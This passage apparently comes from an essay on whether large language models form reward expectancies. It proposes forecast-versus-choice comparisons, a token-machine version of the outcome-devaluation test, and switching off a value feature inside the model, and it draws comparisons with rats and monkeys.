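Berdica and colleagues have had models forecast each arm's reward, but asking for a forecast may create an estimate that the model would not otherwise have made. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that asking models to estimate expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated their bias towards relative value, whereas asking them to think about their feelings for each option had little effect. A better design would give two copies of the model the same record, then ask one for a forecast and the other for a choice.

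A model could pass any of the first three tests by reasoning from the record. It could still have a reward expectancy, just as a person who works out an average on paper has an expectation by the end. But the model may have formed the estimate only because the test required one.

### Making an outcome worthless

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal acts because it expects a particular outcome or out of habit. In the classic version, which *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, an animal learns to work for food. The experimenters then pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill, and check whether it still works for the food. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that after devaluation, moderately trained rats press a lever less, but extensively trained rats tend to keep pressing it.

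A text version could use two machines that give out tokens. Suppose the record shows 15 visits to machine A, 12 of which gave a red token, and five visits to machine B, two of which gave a blue token. The other visits gave nothing. A red token is worth three points and a blue token one point, so A has averaged 2.4 points per visit and B has averaged 0.4. The last visit was to A.

The prompt then announces that red tokens have lost value, and the model must choose again without any new visits. If a red token is now worth one point, A should pay 0.8 points per visit and is still the better machine. If it is worth nothing, B is better. Four kinds of player would respond to the two announcements as follows:

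| Player | Red now worth 1 | Red now worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the commonest or latest choice | A | A |
| Keeps one stored value for each machine | A | A |
| Avoids anything linked to bad news | B | B |
| Combines expected tokens with their new worth | A | B |

Only the last player gives the right answer both times. The second player fails even though its stored value of 2.4 is a reward expectancy, because the announcement doesn't update that value and only another visit to A could correct it. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a model expects no reward. The test detects a more specific expectancy, like that of the monkeys who expected banana and found lettuce.

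A model can pass without planning ahead in detail. *Predictive representations* notes that a system can pass if it stores which outcomes tend to follow an action and combines this with what they are currently worth. A language model can pass even more easily by rereading the record and multiplying the numbers, which a rat can't do. To make this harder, experimenters could forbid written reasoning and lengthen the record with many more visits to A. If the model then kept choosing A after red tokens became worthless, this would resemble the habit of an overtrained rat, and copying would be a plausible explanation.

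### Switching off the estimate

The last test in the first table is the hardest to pass by rereading. Researchers would switch off the internal feature that tracks an option's value, leave the record in the context, and check that the model could still answer factual questions about the record, such as what machine B paid on its third visit. If the model could answer but no longer favoured the better machine, it must have been using the feature to choose. The model would have to choose without written reasoning, since it could otherwise recalculate the averages in writing.

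Demircan and colleagues came close to this test when they switched off Llama's feature for the prediction error but left its features for the values on. The record stayed in the context, so missing information can't explain why Llama's choices got worse. But a model that could no longer read the record properly would also choose badly, so the factual questions are needed to check for that.

In a grid like Fang and Rajan's, switching off such a feature could also damage the network's map. An ordinary bandit task doesn't have this problem because its options have no positions or distances.
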